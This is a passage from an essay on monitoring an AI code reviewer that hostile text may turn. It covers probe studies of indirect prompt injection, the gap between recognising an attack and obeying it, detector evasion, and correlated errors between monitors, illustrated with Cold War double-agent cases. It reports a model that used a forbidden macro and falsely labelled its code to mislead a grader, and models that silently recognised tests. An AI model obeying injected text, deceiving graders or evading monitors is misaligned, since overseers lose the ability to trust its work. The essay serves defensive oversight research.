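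Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, working as agents with tools such as email. The probes were built to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injected instruction. The team trained them on 8 combinations of task, attack and operator's instructions, then tested them on 16 in which all three were new. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while reading the activations in random directions gave average scores of 0.46 to 0.59. For one small model, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909.

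A company that rents a closed model from a vendor usually can't see the model's activations. Dong and colleagues found a partial workaround. They fed records of other models' work into a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and a probe on its activations detected the hostile text about as well as the other models' own probes had. This method can show that a submission contains hostile text, but not whether the company's own reviewer obeyed it, because the probe doesn't read the reviewer's activations.

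### Five methods on the same attacks

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Operant AI, compares five ways of reading internal signals in two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts, all with the trusted task first and the outside material after it. An AI judge assessed each response twice, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the model materially followed the hostile instructions. 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

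The five methods measure different things:

- *PIShield* is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell clean prompts from attacked ones.
- *Attention Tracker* uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Its score rises as selected parts of the model shift attention from the trusted task to the outside material.
- *Role Confusion* measures how closely the outside material resembles, in the model's activations, text from the operator.
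- *The exposure probe* is the one from Dong and colleagues.
- *The Jacobian lens*, an Anthropic tool, finds words that the model is disposed to produce. The version tested looked for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

The table gives each method's AUROC, first for successful attacks and then for failed ones. Both groups are compared with the same benign texts.

| Method | Qwen: succeeded | Qwen: failed | Gemma: succeeded | Gemma: failed |
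|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. On Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 overall and Attention Tracker 0.707, largely because most attacks on Gemma failed. A company that looked only at overall scores could easily choose the wrong tool.

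Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant attack produces a strong sign that the model has recognized it and is also easy for the model to refuse, while a subtler attack may produce a weaker sign and have more effect. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside material as it begins to respond, which is closer to measuring obedience than recognition. This explanation is plausible, but Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect differences in wording, length or type of attack.

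Even with an AUROC of 0.949, most of the company's flags would be false alarms if successful attacks were rare. If the scores for benign texts and successful attacks follow bell curves of equal width, an assumption that roughly reproduces the council's polygraph figures, catching 80 per cent of successful attacks would mean a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent. With 100 such attacks among 100,000 documents, only about 1 flag in 90 would be correct.

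### Recognising an attack and obeying it

The company wants to know whether hostile text changed the verdict, but a detector of hostile text shows only whether such text is present. Gupta and Tembey cite a separate project, BASIS, that measured the gap between the two. Its probe for the presence of hostile text scored a perfect 1.000 on six models. When the researchers used the same probe's output to predict which attacks would succeed, it scored only 0.707. A second probe, trained on whether the model had obeyed, averaged 0.953.

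A model may write that it has recognised an attack and still fail to resist it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Dong's team examined this reasoning in 634 steps where Qwen3-8B had met an injected instruction and the probe had detected it. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0 per cent of these steps the model explicitly recognised the risk and then took no defensive action. In another 30.9 per cent it never mentioned the risk.

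Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They found the internal signal in two models even before the models were trained to act as assistants, so assistant training apparently fails to connect the signal reliably to behaviour. To test this, they inserted a short warning into a model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. The success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent. On the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 34.6 per cent to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 92.4 to 89.7 per cent.

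For the code reviewer, a strong sign of recognition is thus a good reason for a person to read the comment, but poor evidence about the verdict. The reviewer may have noticed the comment and then either rightly rejected the change or approved it anyway.

A signal of influence would be more useful, but it may be harder to get from a monitor than from the models in these experiments. The attacks that Gupta and Tembey print mostly ask for something conspicuous, such as confidential information, whereas a false approval looks like ordinary work. A reviewer also has to pay close attention to the submission to judge it, so heavy attention to outside material is less suspicious than it would be in a model doing another task. The company would have to test Attention Tracker on its own planted cases, comparing flawed changes that the reviewer wrongly approved with similar ones it rejected.

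### Putting internal activity into words

A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that describe a model's activations in words, so investigators may find things they did not think to look for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the first. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

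‖**h** − **h′**‖²

where **h** is the original activation and **h′** the recreated one. Nothing in this formula requires a description to be readable or true. The team made readable descriptions more likely by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text. The finished tools captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Some of the team's experiments suggest that the descriptions reflect what the model is computing. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

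The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning them. The team looked at descriptions from 50 points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of them referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's written output never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. The software company could use the same method to check whether its reviewer recognises planted cases, without relying on the reviewer's own answers.

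In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a training task that prohibited a programming shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and stated in a label in its code that it had not. The descriptions of the model's internal state referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but its output never mentioned this.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these noticeably rarer. When the model read a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points. But they could only check claims about the text itself. Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is in a test, so the team checked whether the measure of test awareness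 rose and fell when it should. It generally did, though on one test it showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The verbaliser is a language model too, and may add its own inferences.

The tool also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A company could run it on a handful of suspicious submissions, but not on all 100,000.

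The second tool is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced. It estimates how a small change in an activation would, on average, affect the model's last layer, then uses that estimate to translate the activation into words the model is disposed to produce. Gupta and Tembey describe a case where Claude Opus 4.5 read suspicious search results. The lens showed that the model had identified a prompt injection, although its answer never mentioned one. But a detector that Gupta and Tembey built from the lens scored 0.519 on successful attacks against Gemma, barely better than guessing. The lens may still help an investigator understand a case that something else has flagged.

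### Where the comparison with the polygraph fails

The company has a large advantage over a polygraph examiner because it can plant cases with known verdicts, read the monitor's internal signals and measure the error rates on its own kind of material. Field studies of the polygraph rarely have an independent way to establish who lied. The company can also repeat a reading on the same submission as often as it likes, while a person who takes a second polygraph has already learned from the first.

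Activations are also closer to the decision than heart rate is, because they are part of the computation that produces the verdict. Heart rate is a side effect of fear, which is an unreliable sign of lying. However, a probe finds only a statistical pattern in the activations, and it may be the wrong one. If the hostile examples in its training data are longer than the benign ones, for instance, the probe may learn to detect length. Gupta and Tembey cite a case study in which length, position or visual appearance could explain a near-perfect score, and other work in which probes became much less accurate on a dataset left out of their training.

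Larger training sets seem to help probes generalize. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between a probe's score on its training data and its score on unfamiliar attacks narrowed as they added examples. But when Gupta and Tembey trained an exposure probe on the same collection of agent tasks and applied it to their own format, it scored only 0.836 overall on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. The company should therefore train a probe on its own code reviews, using hostile and harmless comments that are similar in length and placement.

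The biggest uncertainty is how well the test works against opponents who know about it. The National Research Council worried that trained spies could control their bodily responses and defeat the polygraph. Graves similarly argues that monitoring in general fails once the subject learns to put on an act for it. An AI code reviewer does not rehearse for a test, but if the model is open-weight, a contributor can rehearse on a copy and read its activations as easily as the company can.

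Neither Dong's team nor Gupta and Tembey have tested an attacker who can see the detector's readings. Dong's team added text meant to suppress the signal the probe reads, but the probes for two models still scored 1.000 and 0.956. The team also revised hostile texts until the model obeyed them, and the same probes scored above 0.99. The company can make attacks harder by training its own probe, keeping the weights secret and never revealing a score. It should also have someone who can see the scores attack a copy of the reviewer, because the 0.949 result came from attackers who weren't trying to beat the detector.

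## Evidence from outside the source being checked

Test questions, polygraphs and readings of a model's activations all examine the suspect source, so whoever controls the source can try to influence the result. Many well-known spies were instead exposed by a defector, a stolen file or a bank record that they could not influence. For example, one defector told the CIA that almost all its agents in Cuba were working for Fidel Castro.

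### The Cuban double agents

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, who ran Cuban intelligence in Bratislava, drove an embassy car into Austria and went to American diplomats in Vienna. He had spent much of his career in counterintelligence and had worked with double agents. His main revelation, according to Anderson and Van Atta's newspaper column *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, was that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent. Some had been loyal to Castro from the beginning, and Cuban intelligence had turned the others later.

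According to MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012), Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007, puts the number at four dozen. Coffey (2012), reviewing Latell's book for the CIA's in-house journal, says it was more than four dozen. Neither article gives the total number of agents the CIA had in Cuba, so "nearly every" is hard to turn into a percentage.

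The CIA had vetted many of these agents. Scott Carmichael, a retired counterintelligence investigator at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that "agent after agent defeated CIA polygraph examinations". *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016) quotes him. It comes from a website that campaigns against the polygraph, but it names one of the agents, Nicolás Sirgado, and the CIA examiner whose test he beat. One internal review had rated the CIA's agents in Cuba as good and their reporting as voluminous and comprehensive, though none of the agents was close to major decisions.

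The CIA also had a low opinion of Cuban spies. Latell's *Castro's Secrets* quotes a 1960s CIA document whose author thought Cubans made "good fighters but poor spies". An officer who believes this has little reason to question a passed polygraph, because he doubts the other side could run a convincing double agent.

Aspillaga might himself have been lying. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald as much in September 1987, and compared him to Anatoly Golitsyn, a Soviet defector who had made many unsupported claims about moles in Western services. But Aspillaga supplied names and dates that the CIA could check against its own records, and Cuba had already confirmed part of his account. That July, Cuban state television began a series about the CIA in which double agents described their work and film showed Americans visiting drop-off sites outside Havana. Ten of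 the agents then held a press conference, where they displayed radios and hollow rocks that they said had come from the CIA, and one said the agency had given him a medal.

The ten gave conflicting reasons for going public, as the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* noted. *Time* offered a more convincing reason: their cover was blown once Aspillaga started talking to the CIA. The Cuban government was boasting and is not a neutral source, but the film and equipment would have been hard to explain away. The series exposed 27 double agents, a little over half of Latell's four dozen. The public evidence for the rest comes mainly from Aspillaga.

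Cuba was still studying the CIA's checks in March 1989, when a Cuban counterintelligence officer asked the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, how the CIA vetted its agents and how to train double agents to pass. García Vázquez (2018) found the request in the Stasi's archive.

### Fischer's argument about three countries

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argued in *Doubles Troubles* (2016) that the agency's failure in Cuba was part of a much larger one. The article, summarised in the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, counts nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. Fischer blamed careerism inside the CIA and its reliance on volunteers, whom an enemy service can easily supply.

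The evidence about East Germany comes from people on both sides. Markus Wolf, who had headed its foreign intelligence service, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either worked for the East Germans from the start or changed sides. Two former Stasi officers made a similar claim, and admitted that they had never managed to place an agent inside the CIA, so they relied on double agents and counterespionage. Spymasters tend to exaggerate their successes, but Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also said that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years.

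The Stasi was fallible, since M., the Dutch double agent, worked against it for decades. Fischer also went too far in claiming that all the CIA's intelligence on East Germany from 1961 to 1989 was what Wolf wanted it to know, because double agents could not control what the United States learned from satellites or intercepted messages.

Fischer's case is weaker for the Soviet Union. The KGB did send the CIA false sources after 1985, and their reports reached American policymakers. But the KGB needed Aldrich Ames to identify more than a dozen Soviets who were secretly helping the United States, which suggests that those agents were genuine. *Well that was fast…* (2016) reports that Fischer also believed Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics engineer whom the CIA considered one of its best Soviet agents, had been a double agent. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has since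 published a record of a 1986 Politburo meeting at which the KGB's chairman reported Tolkachev's execution. If Tolkachev had been working for the KGB, it is hard to see why its chairman would have lied to the country's leaders about this.

The CIA argued in its defence that double agents had provided some good intelligence even while the enemy controlled them. This is plausible, because the enemy often has to feed a service true information to be believed. But it doesn't show that the CIA's vetting worked, and a service that doesn't know who controls its source can't tell which of his reports are good.

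### Ames, Hanssen and other traitors

Ames had passed his polygraphs. The CIA had known about many of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, which Ames could explain as an attempt to recruit Chuvakhin. The lunches became incriminating when investigators compared their dates with his bank records and found that large deposits had followed several of them. The FBI then watched Ames, searched his rubbish and arrested him in February 1994.

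Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, went undetected until 2000, when the FBI bought a file on the unknown mole from a former KGB officer. The file included a recording of the mole's voice and a plastic bag with Hanssen's fingerprints. Until then the FBI had been investigating an innocent CIA officer.

Heinz Felfe helped direct West German operations against Soviet espionage while working for the KGB. According to a declassified CIA history, a source inside Polish intelligence provided the lead that exposed him in 1961. William Kampiles stole a secret satellite manual from the CIA in 1977 and sold it to a Soviet officer who was secretly working for the Americans. A defector contradicted GTPROLOGUE's story about his marriage.

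Testing a source directly has sometimes worked. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017) describes tests in Korea in the early 1950s that revealed a large double agent operation. In 1979 a CIA examiner caught a Czech double agent whose service had trained him to beat the polygraph. Sullivan spent 31 years as a CIA polygraph examiner and had reason to defend the method, but these are specific cases. Nobody seems to have published a count of how services exposed their double agents, and a service that catches one through a routine test may keep it secret.

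### How Britain checked its double agents

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, used many of the German agents who were caught or gave themselves up to send false reports to Germany, in an operation called the Double-Cross System. Tar Robertson, who ran the double agents, concluded in June 1943 that he controlled every German agent in Britain, according to a London Review of Books review of Ben Macintyre's *Double Cross*. Postwar records largely supported his conclusion.

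MI5 had to worry that one of its double agents might warn the Germans. In 1941 it spent many hours trying to find out which of two agents, Arthur Owens and Walter Dicketts, was telling the truth about their dealings with German intelligence in Lisbon. Owens said he had told the Germans that MI5 controlled his radio. MI5 eventually locked him up, and the network around him collapsed.

Such stories became easier to check in late 1941, when British codebreakers began reading the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. The messages showed what German officers told one another about the agents, including whether they believed the agents. The officers didn't know the British were reading the messages, so they had no reason to tailor them for London. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes the same check on a double agent in Italy codenamed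 PRIMO, whom the Germans continued to value until the last stages of his case.

The intercepts could not reveal everything in time. Lily Sergeyev, angry that the British had failed to bring her dog to England, planned to use a secret signal in her radio messages to warn the Germans that she was under British control. The British learned of the signal only because she changed her mind and told her case officer.

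The Germans had much less independent evidence. Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, invented a network of sub-agents who appeared to support one another, and wrote their reports himself with help from his case officer. By the spring of 1945 the Office of Strategic Services, an American wartime intelligence agency, controlled at least 15 German agents in France and Germany, spread so widely that the Germans thought they had enough agents behind Allied lines. Cowden explains that the Allies wrote one agent's naval reports to fit what the Germans already knew and to support other agents the Germans trusted. Another agent, in Marseille, helped just by not contradicting a colleague's false reports about troops.

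The Germans also overlooked outside evidence when they had it. The British executed a captured agent, Alphonse Timmerman, and kept writing to Germany in his name, making deliberate mistakes. The Times printed a notice of his death, but the Abwehr went on trusting him. In 1944 the double agents exaggerated how many V-1 flying bombs were landing in the north and west of London, so that the Germans would shorten their aim. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters that correctly showed them falling short, but the Germans believed the agents instead.

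When V-2 rockets followed, the British made the deception harder to check. Their agents reported real damage in central London, but with the times of rockets that had landed several miles short. The Germans could confirm the locations from aerial photographs, which made the false times more believable.

### Independent evidence for a code reviewer

The software company needs evidence that a hostile contributor cannot influence in the way they can influence the AI reviewer. One option is to run the changed code on an isolated computer, without access to real data, and see whether it does what it should. A comment addressed to an AI has no effect on a running program. The main drawback is the staff time needed to build a realistic test environment and decide what to test. A passing test confirms only what it tested, so a flaw that appears only with unusual input may still get through. The company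 should also write some of the tests itself, since the contributor may have supplied the existing ones. An employer checking a résumé can get outside evidence by calling the applicant's previous employers.

Later outcomes provide more evidence, such as faults that customers report, weaknesses that security researchers find, and bad changes that engineers undo. If the company keeps each submission and the version of the model that reviewed it, it can trace a fault back to the approval and check the submission for hostile text. This takes little effort but is slow, and some flaws are never found. It also can't reveal honest changes that the reviewer wrongly rejected, because nobody used them.

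Staff can also review a random sample of approved changes. They should judge each change before seeing the AI's explanation, which hostile text may have influenced. A contributor can't predict which changes staff will check, and the sample gives a fair estimate of how often the AI's approvals are wrong, if staff can recognise the errors.

However, random samples are poor at finding rare attacks. Suppose the reviewer approves 50,000 changes a year, and hostile text has turned it in ten of those cases. If staff check 2 per cent of the approvals, about 20 a week, their chance of picking at least one of the ten is

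1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes that they catch every attack in their sample. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, they would have to check about 26 per cent of approvals, roughly 250 a week. But if one approval in a hundred were wrong, the original 2 per cent sample would contain about ten errors a year.

### What a second monitor adds

Having another model check every change costs far less than having a person do it. Suppose each model misses 5 per cent of hostile changes, and the company blocks a change if either model rejects it. An attack then gets through only if both miss it:

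P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two models each miss 5 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss the same attack 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if the second model misses 60 per cent of the attacks that the first one missed, that figure rises to 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.60). The second model's own miss rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

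| Per 10,000 changes of each kind | Independent errors | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile changes the first model misses | 500 | 500 |
| Hostile changes both models miss | 25 | 300 |
| Honest changes at least one model rejects | 975 | 700 |

The last row assumes that each model also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest changes, with the same overlap. With independent errors, the second model nearly doubles the number of honest changes the company blocks, but it also catches 95 per cent of the attacks the first misses. With a 60 per cent overlap, it catches only 40 per cent of them.

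Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two collections of test questions and a résumé-screening task. In one collection, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options and the models choose among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

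Kim's 60 per cent measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It is a different quantity from the 60 per cent in the calculation, because the company needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. If the only verdicts are "approve" and "reject", two wrong verdicts on the same change always agree. Both 2025 papers also studied older models on ordinary tasks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is closer to the company's problem because its four AI judges were judging material produced under attack. They were almost unanimously wrong about some kinds of request.

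Buying the second model from another vendor may therefore help less than the company hopes. If both models read the same hostile comment, the contributor could influence both, and their agreement may mean as little as the agreement among Garbo's sub-agents. It would be better to give the second model different material, such as the results of the isolated tests or the code without its comments. This would cause some false alarms on code that is hard to understand without comments, and the second model may still miss a subtle flaw for the same reason the first did.

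The company can measure the overlap on its planted cases. If the first model misses 15 of 300 hostile changes and the second model also misses nine of those 15, the overlap is 60 per cent. With only 15 cases, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 84 per cent. To narrow the interval, the company needs more changes that the first model is known to miss, which it can collect by having skilled people attack a copy of that model.

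## Weighing the evidence: false trust and false suspicion

A company that runs several checks on its AI code reviewer will sometimes get contradictory results. A probe might flag a submission that a second model finds harmless, and someone then has to decide whether hostile text turned the reviewer against the company. The CIA had to make a similar decision about Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. Some of its officers were certain the KGB had sent him, others were certain it had not, and they argued for more than a decade.

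### Nosenko's two approaches to the CIA

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later read the files, describes the case in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), an article for the agency's in-house journal. Nosenko, the son of a Soviet minister, worked for the KGB's domestic counterintelligence arm. He offered the CIA information in June 1962, while he was in Geneva with a disarmament delegation. He had a family in Moscow and did not want to defect. The CIA's Soviet division soon concluded that the KGB controlled him.

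In January 1964 Nosenko returned to Geneva and asked to defect at once. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had nothing to do with the killing. The Warren Commission was just starting its investigation, and possible Soviet involvement was one of its most urgent questions.

The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States, and in April 1964 it locked him up and began a hostile interrogation. Goulden (2007), reviewing a memoir by Nosenko's case officer, Tennent Bagley, puts the confinement at 1,277 days. Nosenko admitted to some lies but never to working for the KGB against the Americans. In February 1967 Bagley, by then deputy head of the Soviet division, submitted an 835-page report on the gaps and contradictions in Nosenko's story.

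The CIA's director, Richard Helms, then gave the case to the Office of Security. One of its officers, Bruce Solie, questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and concluded in October 1968 that he was genuine. The CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant the following March. Helms gave Solie a medal for clearing him, about four years after giving Bagley one for concluding that he was a false defector.

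### The case against Nosenko

Bagley had good reasons for suspicion. Western services had recently discovered KGB spies in senior intelligence posts in Britain and West Germany. Michal Goleniewski, the Polish officer whose leads had exposed two of them, also reported a spy in the CIA's Soviet operations. The Soviets had arrested Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky, important CIA sources in Soviet military intelligence, and nobody at the CIA knew whether a traitor had betrayed them. Nosenko said the KGB had caught Popov by monitoring the post, which is what the KGB would have wanted the CIA to believe if it had a spy there.

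Another KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had arrived six months before Nosenko's first approach and predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko then described about ten operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different branches.

Nosenko's account of himself was also poor. He gave three dates for joining the KGB and lied about his rank. He said he had been deputy chief of the section working against the American embassy in Moscow, but did not know about some operations that a deputy chief should have known about. His story about Oswald was hard to believe. He said the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a former Marine radar operator who wanted to live in the Soviet Union, and had decided he was of no interest.

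The GTPROLOGUE operation later proved that the KGB was capable of a similar deception. Bagley never accepted Nosenko. He asked a new CIA director to reopen the case in 1981 and argued it again in his 2007 memoir, *Spy Wars*. According to *Yuri Nosenko*, an online encyclopedia article, Bagley maintained that none of Nosenko's leads exposed a previously unsuspected agent who was still working for the Soviets and had current access to NATO governments' secrets. If he was right, Nosenko's leads harmed the KGB less than one would expect from their number.

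### The case for Nosenko

Many of the contradictions had ordinary causes. Nosenko lied about when he joined the KGB to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. He was a mediocre officer who had kept his job through his parents' influence, and he told the Americans he was more important than he was. Heuer points out that a false defector would probably have learned one date for joining the KGB and stuck to it.

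The CIA itself caused other contradictions. At the 1962 meetings, an officer with mediocre Russian took error-filled notes. A native speaker later made English "transcripts" from poor recordings, mostly by following those notes. Nosenko had reported that the KGB had recruited an American soldier who repaired code machines. The notes called the man a mechanic, and readers assumed he worked on cars. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, the CIA accused him of changing his story. His interrogators had also misunderstood his job. He had called himself a *zamestitel*, which can mean either an assistant or a deputy who knows everything his chief knows.

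The best evidence in Nosenko's favour was his information. Golitsyn had said only that the KGB had bugged the American embassy in Moscow. Nosenko said which offices were bugged and where the microphones were, which persuaded the State Department to tear out the walls. The department found 52 microphones, 47 of them still active. Nosenko also provided leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners who had interested the KGB. The FBI credited Solie's questioning of him with at least nine new counterintelligence cases.

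Nosenko was most likely genuine, as Heuer concluded. It is hard to see why the KGB would have sacrificed so much, and the senior spy he was supposedly protecting never turned up. Nosenko's account of Oswald remains unexplained. John Hart, who reviewed the case for the CIA in 1976, told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that misunderstandings about Nosenko had accumulated, mostly within the agency. Yet even Hart called the Oswald story "incredible" and suggested ignoring it.

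Heuer cited later sources who reported that the KGB would be unwilling to use a staff officer as a double agent or false defector. That argument now looks weaker, because by the time his article appeared in autumn 1987, the KGB staff officer Aleksandr Zhomov had been deceiving the CIA as GTPROLOGUE for several months. It still has some force in Nosenko's case, because Zhomov stayed in Moscow, while a false defector would have spent years under American control.

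### Heuer's five criteria

Heuer wanted to know how capable officers with access to the same case had reached opposite conclusions. He found that they had used different criteria, which had led them to different evidence.

| Criterion | Question it asks | Conclusion about Nosenko | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did the KGB have the motive, opportunity and means to deceive? | Probably false | It shows only what could have happened |
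| Anomalies | Does his story have gaps, contradictions or odd coincidences? | False at first, probably genuine after a review | Honest people make mistakes, and analysts may not know what is normal |
| Litmus test | Does he agree with a source whose reliability is certain? | The CIA mainly used him to test others | The trusted or distrusted source may be the wrong one |
| Cost | Did he reveal more than the KGB would sacrifice? | Genuine | Nobody knows how much the KGB would sacrifice for an important goal |
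| Prediction | Does each theory correctly predict what happens next? | Probably genuine, though nobody made formal predictions | It needs continuing events and analysts willing to be wrong |

Bagley relied heavily on anomalies. An anomaly is evidence of deception only if it is more likely when a source is false than when he is genuine. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if false) / P(evidence if genuine)

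Interrogators noted, for instance, that Nosenko became erratic and upset under aggressive questioning. A genuine defector might react the same way to a false accusation that threatened his future. If the reaction is equally likely from a genuine defector and a false one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Even hundreds of such observations would not make the charge more likely. Heuer judged that a great many of Bagley's points were of this kind.

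Valuable information can suggest that a source is genuine, but worthless information doesn't prove that he is false, because many genuine sources know little. Those who doubted Nosenko also weighed his information unfairly. They gave him no credit for operations that another defector had already reported, because revealing them again did the KGB no further harm, and they doubted the operations nobody else had reported because they couldn't confirm them.

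The litmus test did the most harm. Once the Soviet division had decided Nosenko was false, it distrusted anyone who supported him. Yuriy Loginov, a KGB "illegal" (an officer living abroad under a false identity), had volunteered to the CIA in 1961. Some of his reports backed up Nosenko's story, so the division decided he was false too. The CIA arranged his arrest in South Africa, where two of its officers questioned him for over three months without getting a confession. The agency then encouraged a plan to hand him over in a prisoner exchange, although he begged it not to.

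In July 1969, Loginov resisted for four hours at the exchange point before his captors forcibly handed him over to the KGB. Later reports suggested that the Soviets may have executed him. The CIA had put Nosenko on its payroll four months before the exchange, so it had already abandoned the belief on which it had condemned Loginov.

The CIA might have corrected the mistake sooner if it had tested the predictions of Bagley's theory. The theory implied that a long interrogation would probably break Nosenko, that his best leads would prove worthless and that investigators would find the spy in the CIA. Nosenko did not break, several leads exposed valuable KGB agents, and investigators found no such spy. But nobody had written these predictions down as tests, so the theory's supporters could explain each failure away. Heuer had believed the theory himself and began to doubt it as its predictions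 failed.

### From general suspicion to general trust

James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, believed that the KGB had a spy high in the agency and was using false defectors and agents to protect that spy. Critics called this theory the "monster plot", and John Hart used the name as the title of his 1976 CIA study of the affair, *The Monster Plot*.

Hart objected mainly that the theory made it impossible to confirm anything. An intelligence service normally trusts a report more when independent sources agree with it. But if every Soviet source might be part of one deception, no source is independent, and agreement becomes suspicious. In one example from the CIA study, Nosenko suggested recruiting two Soviet diplomats, Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev. Reliable independent information indicated that both might be open to an approach. The Soviet division took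 this as a sign that the KGB was offering them as bait.

Hart could not say how many agents and defectors the CIA lost because of this attitude. It was especially dangerous because almost all of the agency's best sources inside the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, and volunteers were the people Angleton most distrusted. The theory also damaged the careers of several innocent CIA officers who came under suspicion as the supposed spy.

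Angleton's defenders also have a point. At a 2012 conference, Bagley objected that calling Angleton paranoid made real Soviet deceptions look imaginary (Hoffman and Ostermann 2014, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*). Goulden cites Bagley as saying that Angleton opposed Nosenko's harsh confinement. Heuer thought the CIA would have been irresponsible not to investigate the theory, given what it knew at the time. He thought the mistake was to stop questioning the theory as contrary evidence built up.

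Burton Gerber's 1971 study, which judged that most of the sources Angleton condemned were probably genuine, became influential after Angleton left. Orleans reports that it helped make the Soviet division willing to work with volunteers again. This correction was sound, but some officers became too trusting. Paul Redmond later described officers who refused to believe that the enemy could control their sources, "particularly when promotions were involved". He believed the reaction against Angleton allowed spies inside the CIA to go undetected and enemy-controlled sources to flourish.

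Gerber had shown that Angleton's methods produced many false alarms, which is a good reason to stop using them but doesn't mean that the next volunteer is genuine. Similarly, a company whose injection detector has flagged hundreds of harmless submissions would be right to distrust the detector, but it might also wrongly conclude that nobody is attacking its reviewer.

### When to recheck a monitor

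The CIA largely treated Nosenko's case as a choice between believing him and forcing him to confess. An easy recheck, such as accurately translating the 1962 recordings, would have removed several grounds for suspicion. The company can decide when a recheck is worthwhile by comparing the harm of trusting a disloyal monitor with the harm of distrusting a loyal one.

Let *p* be the probability that hostile text turned the reviewer on a particular submission. A needless recheck costs *C*, and a compromise that nobody catches costs *L*. If the company rechecks, its expected cost from needless work is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. Assuming that a recheck always finds a compromise, the company should recheck when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is when

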